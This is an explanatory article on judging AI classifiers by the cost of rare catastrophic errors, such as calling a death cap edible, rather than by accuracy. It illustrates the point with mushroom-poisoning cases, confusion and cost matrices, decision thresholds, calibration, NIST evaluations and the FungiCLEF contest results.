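# Evaluating AI Systems on Rare Catastrophic Confusions Instead of Average Accuracy

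## What is a catastrophic confusion, and what does accuracy leave out?

A classifier assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a payment to "fraud" or "genuine". Developers usually sum up a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, but some mistakes do much more harm than others. A forager loses a meal if an app labels an edible mushroom poisonous, but may die after eating a death cap that the app labeled edible. A catastrophic confusion is an error like the one with the death cap, in which a classifier gives a particular wrong answer for a particular true class and the harm is far greater than that of an ordinary error.

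One catastrophic confusion affected a family in Wuhan, China, in 2026. *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (长江日报 [Changjiang Daily], July 2026) reports that the family picked wild mushrooms that looked like a prized edible species and checked them with an AI identification tool, which answered "non-toxic". All three people who ate the mushrooms fell ill, and doctors moved the nine-year-old son into intensive care with acute liver failure. He went home after eight days in hospital. A second account, *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (人民日报健康客户端 [People's Daily health app], 2026), adds that the parents had picked mushrooms for years and wanted the AI as an extra check. In this account, the AI did not indicate that the mushrooms were poisonous, which is slightly weaker than calling them non-toxic. An evaluator would have to decide whether to treat silence about poison as an answer of "edible", as the family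 did.

Amatoxins, the toxins in this case, leave little chance to correct the mistake in time. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) describes a symptom-free period averaging eight to ten hours, followed by up to two days of vomiting and diarrhoea. The patient then appears to recover while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues, and finally several organs fail. The boy in Wuhan seemed in fair condition on admission, but his liver enzymes reached ten times their normal level overnight and later peaked at more than a hundred times normal.

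### What the French poisoning figures can show

One family's illness proves that the error happens but doesn't show how often. French specialists have raised the possibility that it is now common. On 10 November 2026, Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported that they suspected AI identification was behind a jump in cases. A few days later, Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, gave figures from the poison centre in Bordeaux, which recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in its region in October 2026, against 74 in October 2025. Leduc's headline holds AI responsible, but the article doesn't give the number of people among the 211 who had used an app. The French government was more cautious. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026) reported nearly 500 poisonings nationally in September and more than 200 in the first part of October. It noted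 that poison centres had traced some confusions between species to wrong identifications by smartphone apps, but it didn't give a number.

We should want that number before blaming the apps, because total poisonings can change a lot without AI. *Mushroom season* (2023), a notice from the French food and health safety agency ANSES, reports that poisonings rose by half between the 2021 and 2022 seasons, from 1,269 to 1,923. Only 30 of the 1,923 people had used an identification app. Even if the app was at fault every time, those 30 would make up less than 5% of the increase. The share in 2026 may well be higher, because many more people now carry a chatbot that can read photographs. The total is also a poor guide to harm. Between the same two seasons, severe cases fell from 41 to 37 and deaths from four to two.

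AI may also have changed how many people call poison centres. *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Noovo Info, describes French poison centres swamped since the summer by callers frightened by AI answers, some of them over a yoghurt one day past its date or a salad that had contained a slug. The head of the Paris centre dates the surge to 23 July, when Google introduced its AI overviews in France, and says that at least half of callers mention consulting Google or a chatbot, which often supplied the centre's number. Calls to the Bordeaux centre were up 51% in July and August, before the peak of the mushroom season. So part of the October rise in Bordeaux could be mild poisonings that nobody would have reported a year earlier. This is a conjecture, but the published counts do not rule it out.

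Even if every victim had used an app, the poison centres' counts could not give an error rate. The centres hear about people who fell ill but not about foragers whose app correctly warned them off, so the counts lack the denominator needed to calculate one. Measuring the error rate requires a test with known answers.

### Counting errors by kind

Suppose that evaluators test two models on the same 10,000 mushrooms, of which 500 are poisonous and 9,500 edible. Model A makes 150 errors and Model B makes 500. Model A's accuracy is therefore 98.5% and Model B's is 95%, and on a leaderboard Model A wins comfortably. A confusion matrix, the table that counts for each true class how often the system gave each answer, separates the errors by kind. Here are both models' matrices side by side (that the number 495 turns up twice is a coincidence):

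| True class | A answers "poisonous" | A answers "edible" | B answers "poisonous" | B answers "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous (500) | 400 | 100 | 495 | 5 |
| Edible (9,500) | 50 | 9,450 | 495 | 9,005 |

Each cell that holds errors corresponds to a confusion pair, an ordered pair of true class and wrong answer. The order matters because "poisonous called edible" has very different consequences from "edible called poisonous". Model A makes the dangerous error 100 times and Model B makes it five times. Nearly all of Model B's errors are edible items called poisonous, which only waste a meal.

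The confusion rate is the share of cases in one class that get a particular wrong answer. For poisonous mushrooms called edible, it is 100 out of 500 (20%) for Model A and 5 out of 500 (1%) for Model B. Doctors and statisticians more often quote its complement, sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that the system catches, which is 80% for Model A and 99% for Model B. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags as dangerous. It is 50 out of 9,500 (0.5%) for Model A and 495 out of 9,500 (5.2%) for Model B.

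Readers can easily confuse the rate of dangerous errors among poisonous cases with the rate among all cases. Model A's 100 dangerous errors are 20% of the poisonous mushrooms but only 1% of the 10,000, and "dangerous errors in 1% of cases" sounds tolerable. The two figures differ because of prevalence, the share of all cases that truly belong to a given class, which is 5% for poisonous mushrooms in this test. If the prevalence changes, the 1% figure changes too, even though the model is the same. In a collection with 50 poisonous mushrooms among 10,000, Model A would miss about ten of them and raise about 52 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to 99.4%, but it would still label one in five poisonous mushrooms as edible.

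For a forager about to cook, the relevant denominator is the number of mushrooms that the model called edible. In the original test, Model A called 9,550 mushrooms edible and was dangerously wrong about 100 of them, or about one in 96. For Model B, the rate was one in 1,802. This rate also depends on prevalence, so a test-set figure applies in the forest only if poisonous species are about as common there as in the test set.

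With more than two classes, sensitivity no longer determines the confusion rate. Quesma gave 1,040 photographs of 55 species to a range of recent AI models and asked each for only a list of the five most likely species. In figures that appear to pool all the models, the first guess was right for the death cap 46% of the time. That is a low sensitivity, but the errors were not equally dangerous. In 17% of cases the first guess was an edible species such as the grisette. In another 15% it was a different poisonous mushroom, usually a destroying angel, and anyone who believed that answer would still have avoided eating the death cap.

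Two other species in the same test show how badly accuracy can mislead. Models recognised the edible hornbeam bolete in only 9% of cases and the deadly fool's funnel in 30%, but their mistakes on the fool's funnel were more dangerous: 49% of the answers for it named an edible mushroom, while 73% of the answers for the bolete just named another edible species.

Published error rates seldom come with this breakdown. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a 2026 study in the journal *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool failed almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. That error is very unlikely to harm anyone, but it lowers a tool's accuracy as much as calling a death cap edible.

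### Putting a price on each error

Evaluators can compare the two models with a single number, without treating their errors as equal, by using a cost matrix. In the standard form, set out in Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, this table gives a penalty for each combination of a case's true class and the class the system assigns, usually with zero for correct answers. Expected cost is the average penalty per case. To calculate it, evaluators multiply the prevalence of the true class by the confusion rate and the penalty for each confusion pair, then add up the results.

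Say that calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 100 and calling an edible one poisonous costs 1. Then:

- Model A: 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.95 × (50/9,500) × 1 = 1.005 per case
- Model B: 0.05 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.95 × (495/9,500) × 1 = 0.0995 per case

Model A, which wins on accuracy, has about ten times the expected cost of Model B. Its expected cost is even slightly higher than that of a useless tool that answers "poisonous" to everything, which would waste all 9,500 edible mushrooms at a cost of 0.95 per case. Accuracy, in turn, fails to distinguish Model B from a tool that answers "edible" to everything. Both score 95%, although that tool's expected cost is 5 per case.

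The choice of 100 is a debatable assumption, but Model B ranks higher at any penalty above about 4.7 to 1. Someone would have to think a poisoning is less than about five times as bad as a wasted meal to prefer Model A.

A comparison by accuracy nonetheless favors Model A. Turney points out that if every correct answer costs 0 and every error costs 1, expected cost equals the error rate. With those penalties, Model A costs 0.015 per case and Model B costs 0.05. Comparing models by accuracy therefore assumes a cost matrix with the same penalty for every error. An evaluator who reports accuracy because the true costs are uncertain is still choosing costs, and almost nobody would defend equal penalties for mushrooms.

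A matrix with more classes than poisonous and edible can separate more dangerous mistakes from less dangerous ones. ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) lists mistaking the jack-o'-lantern for a chanterelle among the most frequent confusions of the 2024 season. The jack-o'-lantern causes digestive trouble, sometimes severe. The agency's most serious cases often involved the death cap, which can destroy the liver and which people can mistake for a parasol mushroom. A two-class matrix would penalise both mistakes equally, because each calls a poisonous mushroom edible. Of the 1,363 people with symptoms who contacted poison centres that season, 3.1% had severe poisoning and three died, so most confusions that reach a poison centre are far from catastrophic.

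Penalties can also vary within a single cell. Turney gives the example of a misdiagnosis that does more damage in an elderly patient, and suggests splitting the class into "sick and young" and "sick and elderly" so that each can have its own fixed penalty. The low penalty for a false alarm also needs some thought. A false alarm about one mushroom wastes a meal, but it can also lead to a call to a poison centre. At the Marseille centre, emergency doctors looking for an antidote use the same phone line as people asking about yoghurt. Calls there were recently up 140%, and the head of the centre told Agence France-Presse that waiting times could now have grave consequences for patients in mortal danger.

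Turney's matrix can include an extra row for cases that the system assigns to "unknown". Abstention means answering "unknown" or referring the case to a person instead of classifying it, and it can have its own penalty, lower than that of a dangerous error. Quesma's test did not allow abstention. In a follow-up, Quesma asked chatbots an ordinary question about hand-picked photographs of poisonous mushrooms. For one photograph, all eight answers named an edible species, but seven of them also told the user not to eat it. These answers count as eight catastrophic confusions if only the species name is scored, but as one if the score depends on what a user who followed the advice would do.

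### Why correcting for class size is not enough

Evaluators have known for a long time that accuracy flatters a system when one class is rare, and they have standard remedies. The F1 score of a class combines precision (of the mushrooms the model called poisonous, how many were) with recall, which is another name for sensitivity. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of poisonous mushrooms caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number missed. Macro-averaging means calculating a score separately for each class and then taking the plain average, so that a class with 500 cases counts as much as one with 9,500. Applied to the two models, these remedies disagree:

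| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 for the poisonous class | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Macro-averaged recall | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| Expected cost at 100 to 1 (lower is better) | 1.005 | 0.0995 |

F1 leaves out the thousands of edible mushrooms that each model got right, which corrects for the rarity of the poisonous ones. But it weights FP and FN equally, so a wasted meal still counts as much as a poisoning, and Model B's 495 false alarms give it a low F1. Averaging F1 over both classes doesn't change the models' ranking.

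Macro-averaged recall does rank Model B first, but because poisonous mushrooms are rare in this test, not because missing them is dangerous. Edible mushrooms outnumber poisonous ones 19 to 1, so each missed poisonous mushroom lowers the average 19 times as much as each false alarm. The score is in effect a cost matrix whose 19-to-1 penalty comes from the make-up of the test set. With equal numbers of each class, the penalty would be 1 to 1 and the score would equal accuracy. If poisonous mushrooms were the majority, a false alarm would lower the score more than a missed poisonous mushroom. A macro-average over species also ignores harm. The hornbeam bolete and the fool's funnel would count equally, and the bolete would lower the average more even though its mix-ups are harmless.

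Macro-averaged scores are common even where it is obvious which confusion is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* reports that a 2022 snake identifier, which Bolon and colleagues trained on 386,006 photographs, had a macro-averaged F1 of 92.2% and an accuracy of 96.0% for species and 99.0% for genus. A doctor treating a bite cannot work out from these figures how often the model classifies a venomous snake as harmless. The 4% of species errors could all be confusions between harmless snakes, or many of them could be vipers identified as harmless species.

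## How do error costs change the score and the best decision?

The error costs used to rank finished models can also be used to choose a model's answer in each case. Many classifiers first assign a probability to every class, and a separate step turns the probabilities into an answer. Usually that step picks the most probable class, which minimizes the error rate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out a rule that minimizes expected cost instead. For each available answer, the classifier multiplies the answer's cost under each possible true class by the probability of that class and adds up the products. It then gives the answer with the lowest total.

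### The threshold for two classes

Take a mushroom with a probability p of being poisonous. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss (a poisonous mushroom called edible) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm, and let correct answers cost nothing. Then:

- the answer "edible" has an expected cost of p × c_FN
- the answer "poisonous" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP

"Poisonous" is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Moving the terms with p to one side gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the cautious answer is cheaper when

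p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which the system should give the cautious answer. With equal costs it is 1/2, so the system picks the more probable class. At 100 to 1 it is 1/101, or just under 1%. A mushroom that is 98% likely to be edible should therefore be labelled "poisonous", because calling it edible has an expected cost of 2, against 0.98 for calling it poisonous. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. At such a low threshold the label is advice about what to do, and "don't eat this" would describe it better than "poisonous".

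The formula also works when correct answers have costs or benefits of their own. c_FP and c_FN are then the extra cost of being wrong rather than right about the same kind of case. Elkan shows how easily people get these costs wrong, using a matrix published with a German dataset of loan applicants. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to everything else. But refusing a loan moves no money, whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. A consistent matrix would assign 0 to any refusal, 5 to a default and −1 to a repaid loan.

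Both matrices give a threshold of a one-in-six chance of default and rank two models in the same order on the same applicants, but their totals differ. Elkan compares two banks with four customers each. The first approves one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, and the second makes four loans that are all repaid. The second bank is 8 units better off, whereas the difference is only 6 under the published matrix. The mistake therefore matters when an evaluator compares costs between groups with different shares of good customers.

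### Many classes and the answer "unknown"

With more than two classes, there is no single threshold, but the same rule applies. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 95% chance of showing an edible grisette, 3% a death cap and 2% a destroying angel. Naming an edible species when the mushroom is deadly costs 100, and any other wrong name costs 1. The model can also answer "unknown", which costs 0.5 to account for asking an expert.

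| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Grisette | 0.03 × 100 + 0.02 × 100 = 5 |
| Death cap | 0.95 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.97 |
| Destroying angel | 0.95 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Unknown | 0.5 |

"Unknown" has the lowest expected cost, even though the model is 95% sure of the species. Without that option, the answer with the lowest expected cost would be "death cap", which has a probability of only 3%. The forager would then be told that the mushroom is a death cap when it probably isn't, which is a good reason to let the list of answers differ from the list of classes. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives the example of a brain scan, where the classes are "tumor" and "no tumor" but the decisions might be to operate, send the patient home or do more tests.

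In the two-class case, abstaining is the best decision over a middle range of probabilities. If "unknown" costs 0.5 and the other costs are 100 and 1, "edible" has the lowest expected cost below a 0.5% chance of poison, and "poisonous" has the lowest above 50%. Cases in between should go to the expert. This range shrinks as the cost of abstaining rises. At the 1/101 threshold, both ordinary answers have an expected cost of about 0.99, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than that. Turney describes the same comparison for a learning system that can pay a teacher to classify a difficult case.

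Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, tested the many-class rule on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They designated 100 classes "sensitive" and assigned a cost of 200 to giving a sensitive image an insensitive label. The reverse error cost 5, and errors within a group cost 1 or 2. When the network gave its most probable class, it was right 68.3% of the time, at an average cost of 6.47. When it used the same probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, accuracy fell to 61.2% and the average cost fell to 2.38. They chose the costs more or less arbitrarily and assigned classes to the groups at random, so the size of the reduction doesn't carry over to a real task. The experiment shows that changing only how the answer is chosen from the probabilities, without retraining, can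 cut the average cost by more than half even as accuracy falls.

### Why the probabilities have to be right near the threshold

The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often the event occurs. Among mushrooms assigned a 2% chance of being poisonous, about 2 in 100 should be poisonous. When the threshold is near 1%, a small absolute error in the probability can change the answer. Suppose a model assigns a 0.5% chance to a group of mushrooms of which 3% are poisonous. Following the rule means calling them all edible at an apparent cost of 0.5 per mushroom, but the real cost is 3, about three times the cost of calling them all poisonous.

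Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that good decisions require a model to be calibrated only around the threshold. If the true frequency of poison is above 1% wherever the model gives a probability above 1%, and below 1% wherever it gives a lower one, it doesn't matter if the model confuses a 40% chance with a 70% chance. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that gives every mushroom a 5% chance of being poisonous, in a collection where 5% are, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the poisonous mushrooms from the safe ones.

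Some models rank cases well but assign probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan describes this pattern in naive Bayesian classifiers, where it arises because they treat each feature as independent evidence. The remedy is to choose the cut-off by experiment, as the score that gives the lowest total error cost on labeled examples. Those examples must be separate from the final test set, or the cut-off will partly fit chance patterns in that set.

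Another approach is to change the training data so that a learner with a built-in threshold of 1/2 behaves as if the threshold were lower. Elkan proved how large the change should be. For a threshold of 1/101, developers would keep all the poisonous examples and one in every hundred edible ones. But Elkan advised against relying on rebalancing, because it had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

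### When danger is more or less common in use than in the test

A probability that is right for one collection of mushrooms can be wrong for another, because it partly reflects how common poisonous mushrooms were in the first. Elkan derives the correction from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement (a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19):

new odds = old odds × (odds of poison in the new population / odds of poison in the old population)

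Suppose 0.5% of the mushrooms in a model's training set were poisonous, and the model outputs a 0.2% probability of poison for a mushroom from a wood where 5% are poisonous. The base odds of poison are 1/19 in the wood, up from 1/199 in the training set. Multiplying the model's odds by the same factor, about 10.5, gives a corrected probability of about 2.1%. This is above the 1/101 threshold, so the right answer changes from "edible" to "poisonous".

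Evaluators can correct an expected cost for the prevalences expected in use without collecting a new test set. As Ferrer notes, prevalences and confusion rates enter the formula separately, so an evaluator can keep the measured confusion rates and change only the prevalences. If the prevalence of poisonous mushrooms in the earlier example were 0.5% instead of 5%, Model A's expected cost would fall from 1.005 to about 0.105, and Model B's from 0.0995 to about 0.057. Model B's expected cost would still be lower, but by a factor of about two instead of ten.

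Both corrections assume that only the proportions have changed, so the poisonous mushrooms in the wood resemble those in the test. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in many medical settings, where a disease produces the features that a model observes. The assumption would fail if the test contained mostly jack-o'-lanterns and the wood mostly death caps, because a model may miss one far more often than the other. Treating each species as a separate class helps because each can then have its own prevalence. Adjusting for prevalence cannot correct for foragers taking blurrier photographs than those in the test.

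### Comparing a model with a blind answer

An expected cost of 1.005 is hard to judge by itself, since it depends on the units of the cost matrix and on the prevalences. Ferrer recommends dividing it by the expected cost of the best blind answer, which is the single answer with the lowest expected cost if given to every case. On the resulting scale, called the normalised expected cost, a perfect system scores 0, and a system that scores above 1 does worse than the best blind answer. In the mushroom example, the best blind answer is "poisonous", which has an expected cost of 0.95 per case, so Model A scores 1.06 and Model B scores 0.10.

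In the ImageNet experiment, giving every image the same sensitive label would cost about 4.70 per image under the matrix that Hartnett and colleagues used. Dividing the network's average cost by that figure gives a score of about 1.38 when it chooses the most probable label. Its decisions therefore had a higher cost than using a single fixed label, despite 68.3% accuracy across 1,000 classes. Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost reduces the score to about 0.51.

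A score above 1 points to a fault in the step that turns probabilities into answers. Ferrer observes that a system with a well-chosen threshold should never do worse than a blind answer, since it could always give that answer instead. So Model A might be good at telling mushrooms apart but have its threshold in the wrong place. Its developers could check this if they had its probabilities as well as its answers.

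With two classes, the costs and prevalence affect the normalised score only through the ratio (c_FN × prevalence) / (c_FP × (1 − prevalence)). A 100-to-1 cost ratio when 1% of cases are dangerous gives nearly the same score as equal costs when half are dangerous. A cost ratio therefore means little without the prevalence.

Weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, also compares a weighted total of errors with a baseline. It equals 1 minus the model's total penalty divided by the total expected by chance. The chance baseline assumes that the model's answers are shuffled among the cases, so each answer stays as frequent as before but has no connection with the truth. Researchers often use weighted kappa for ordered grades, such as stages of a disease, with a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the grades. An error of four grades therefore gets 16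 times the penalty of an error of one. Squared penalties are symmetric, so calling the worst stage healthy gets the same penalty as calling a healthy patient the worst stage, but an evaluator can choose asymmetric weights instead.

The chance baseline in weighted kappa can be misleading when one error is catastrophic. With weights of 100 and 1, Model A has a weighted kappa of 0.79 and Model B has 0.98. Model A's score looks respectable even though the model does worse than answering without looking at the mushroom. The baseline shuffles Model A's answers, and because most of them are "edible", it would call nearly all the poisonous mushrooms edible. This gives the baseline a very large weighted error, so it is easy to beat.

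### Costs fixed in advance: speaker recognition

Ferrer finds that expected cost is standard practice in speech processing but rare elsewhere in machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker-recognition evaluations since 1996, in which systems decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. NIST publishes the costs and the assumed prevalence of the target speaker, called the prior, before teams submit their results. In the plan for the 2024 round, NIST (2024) defined the detection cost as

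cost of a miss × prior × miss rate + cost of a false alarm × (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate

and divided it by the cost of the best blind answer. Both errors cost 1, which looks like the assumption behind accuracy, but the priors were only 0.01 and 0.005. After the division, the score equals the miss rate plus 99 times the false-alarm rate for the first prior, or 199 times for the second. NIST averages the two. Consider a system that misses 2% of target speakers and accepts 1% of strangers. Its two scores would be 1.01 and 2.01, for an average of about 1.5, so it would do worse than a system that rejected everybody.

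NIST also sets the threshold. Teams submit a log-likelihood ratio for each recording, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if somebody else is. NIST applies the threshold that its costs and prior imply, so badly calibrated scores lead to errors that raise a team's cost. It also calculates a minimum cost, using the threshold that would have worked best in hindsight. The difference between the actual and minimum costs is a rough measure of how much of the team's cost came from poor calibration.

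*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes the detection cost used in these evaluations from 1997, states that the prior doesn't have to match the proportion of target speakers in the test data. Test designers can include far more target speakers than would appear in a real application, so they have enough cases to measure the miss rate.

Fixing the parameters in advance stops teams from picking costs that favor their own systems, but it doesn't make the costs right, and the parameters have changed between evaluations. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used priors of 0.01 and 0.05, which gave the false-alarm rate weights of 99 and 19. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated parameters among that round's new features. The same system would get a different score under each year's rules, even with identical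 error rates.

### When nobody knows the exact costs

A standard score is a risky fallback for evaluators who can't name exact costs, because it can favor the worse classifier. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) gives the example of an invented factory that sorts electronic components by durability. Classifier B scores higher than classifier A on both accuracy (75% to 62%) and F1 (0.77 to 0.59). But A earns the factory 3.5 per component and B loses it 3.5, mainly because B more often puts a short-lived component in a device that needs a long-lived one, which loses 335 each time. The two kinds of component are equally common, so correcting for class size wouldn't help.

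Dyrland and colleagues argue that a valid score must be a weighted sum of the confusion matrix's cells, with fixed weights that reflect each cell's value. F1 can't take this form. They also report that rough values, with errors as large as 20% of the largest value, still misrank fewer classifiers than F1 and other popular scores do. This result is encouraging for ordinary problems but less so for catastrophic confusions. If a poisoning costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, an error of 20% of the largest value is 20 times the cost of a false alarm.

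Cost curves let evaluators postpone the choice. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot a model's expected cost against a horizontal axis that combines prevalence and cost:

x = (prevalence × c_FN) / (prevalence × c_FN + (1 − prevalence) × c_FP)

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong. (Drummond and Holte also call this "normalized expected cost", but Ferrer and NIST divide by the cost of a blind answer instead.) Each model with a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-positive rate at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. The two blind answers are the diagonals. The lines for the mushroom models cross at about 0.20, which at 5% prevalence corresponds to the 4.7-to-1 ratio where their ranking changes. A ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to 0.84. Model A has a lower expected cost than both blind answers only up to 0.83, and Model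 B up to 0.99.

A cost curve can expose failures that a table of results hides. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of an earlier comparison of cost-sensitive methods on a sonar dataset. The earlier comparison had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. Classifiers trained on duplicated examples of one class beat both constant predictions, always choosing one class or always choosing the other, only between 0.28 and 0.75 on the horizontal axis. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 lay outside that range, so at those ratios the experiment had compared classifiers that were all worse than a constant prediction. Cost curves only work for two classes, though, so they can't represent a 55-species cost matrix.

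Medical researchers more often use net benefit, the basis of the decision curve analysis that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It counts the dangerous cases caught and subtracts the false alarms at an exchange rate set by the decision threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / all cases) − (false positives / all cases) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 1/101, a hundred false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one poisonous mushroom. Per 10,000 mushrooms, Model B's net benefit is equivalent to catching 490 poisonous ones with no false alarms, compared with about 400 for Model A and 405 for calling everything poisonous. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside curves for calling everything poisonous and calling nothing poisonous. Ferrer shows that net benefit is a rescaled expected cost and prefers normalised expected cost, where 1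 always marks the best blind answer, meaning the best single answer to give for every mushroom. Net benefit has no such fixed reference value, so a decision curve includes the blind answers for comparison.

If the curves of two models cross, evaluators may still want a single number. They usually choose the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common score at the two general conferences, where more than half of the papers on two-class problems used it. AUC was the most common at the health conference.

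The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that AUC weights error costs differently for different models. In Flores and colleagues' version of the argument, which applies to calibrated models, AUC reflects a model's expected cost averaged over many thresholds, and the model's own scores determine the weight of each threshold. If a model gives most mushrooms about a 30% chance of being poisonous, its AUC mostly reflects thresholds near 30%, where a poisoning counts as little more than twice as bad as a wasted meal. For a second model with different scores, AUC would reflect a different mix of costs on the same mushrooms. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages over the same bell-like "beta" distribution of costs for every model.

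Defenders of AUC reply that the objection depends on how people set thresholds. José Hernández-Orallo, Peter Flach and Cèsar Ferri showed in 2012 that AUC can also be interpreted as assuming that users choose what share of cases to flag, with every share equally likely. This describes a hospital that will treat its highest-risk patients but doesn't yet know how many beds it will have. Flores and colleagues accept AUC for quotas of this kind. But a forager has no quota and decides on each mushroom separately, using a threshold that depends on costs. Flores and colleagues also find the H-measure awkward, because few practitioners could justify the parameter that sets the spread of its distribution.

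Their own method needs only the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and it averages the expected cost evenly between them. They tested it on models that predict breast cancer, using thresholds of 1.66% to 3% for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen. These thresholds imply that missing a cancer is roughly 32 to 59 times as bad as treating a woman unnecessarily. Of the four models they compared, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst Brier score (the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes), at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When they restricted the same score to the plausible thresholds, that model became the best, with an average cost about 18% below the rest. The ranking reversed because the full Brier score had given most of its weight to thresholds that no doctor would use, and correcting this didn't require an exact cost. The result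 comes from a single dataset, and the method doesn't yet cover more than two classes.

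## What happened when species-identification contests priced dangerous errors?

In 2023 and 2024, FungiCLEF and SnakeCLEF, two annual contests in identifying fungi and snakes from photographs, tried out cost matrices, which give dangerous errors larger penalties than ordinary ones. The organisers also scored how well the models named the species, so the results show whether the same teams did well on both measures. The models are now out of date and their error rates are weak evidence about current AI, but how teams responded to the penalties is still informative.

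### A price of 100 for a missed poisonous mushroom

FungiCLEF's photographs came mostly from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public record their finds and experts confirm the species. Models had to choose among 1,604 species, or answer "unknown" for a species that was absent from the training data. Picek, Šulc and colleagues, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, set out the costs that the contest introduced that year:

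- 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible
- 1 for calling an edible mushroom poisonous
- 0 for anything else, including a wrong species on the right side of the line

"Edible" here means only "not listed as poisonous", so it includes many fungi that nobody would cook. The poison cost is the average of these costs over all observations. The organisers separately scored species error, the share of observations with the wrong species name, and then added the two. In the combined score, calling a death cap a grisette carries a penalty of 101, while calling it a destroying angel carries a penalty of 1.

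Four teams reached the final evaluation in 2023. Team meng18 ranked first on both species error (0.249) and poison cost (0.153), and the two rankings differed only in the order of second and third place.

The overview contradicts itself about how often the dangerous error happened. One passage gives meng18 a rate of 5.31% for poisonous mushrooms called edible and 2.05% for the reverse, while another puts the dangerous rate at 2–2.5% for every team. The published costs settle the matter. If 5.31% is the dangerous rate, then

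100 × prevalence × 0.0531 + (1 − prevalence) × 0.0205 = 0.153

which gives a prevalence of 2.5%. The same calculation gives 2.5% for each of the other three teams, as it should, since they all faced the same test. With the two rates swapped, the implied prevalence would range from 5% to nearly 12%. So the winner called about one in 19 poisonous mushrooms edible, and the last-placed team called about one in six edible.

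Misses made up nearly 90% of meng18's poison cost. At that prevalence, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point would have offset a rise of about 2.6 points in the false-alarm rate. All four teams had false-alarm rates between 2% and 2.6%, so they probably had room to be more cautious. Picek and colleagues note that meng18 added a training objective for recognising poisonous species, but no team tuned its decisions to every cost.

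### When the more accurate model had the higher poison cost

The organisers kept the same costs in 2024 and based the official ranking on the combined score. Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024), in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, describe the winning entry, which they submitted as team IES. They also list the five best teams, using one submission per team for all the scores:

| Team | Species error | Poison cost | Sum |
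|---|---|---|---|
| IES | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |
| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.415 | 0.684 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 0.713 |

Chirmy named the right species, or correctly answered "unknown", 73% of the time, compared with 61% for upupup. But chirmy's poison cost was almost six times as high as upupup's. Anyone choosing between the two for foragers by accuracy would have picked chirmy.

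Across the five teams, the two rankings are negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order). Five teams is a very small sample, and the way they were selected also pushes the correlation downward. They are the top five on the sum of the two scores, which excludes teams that did badly on both.

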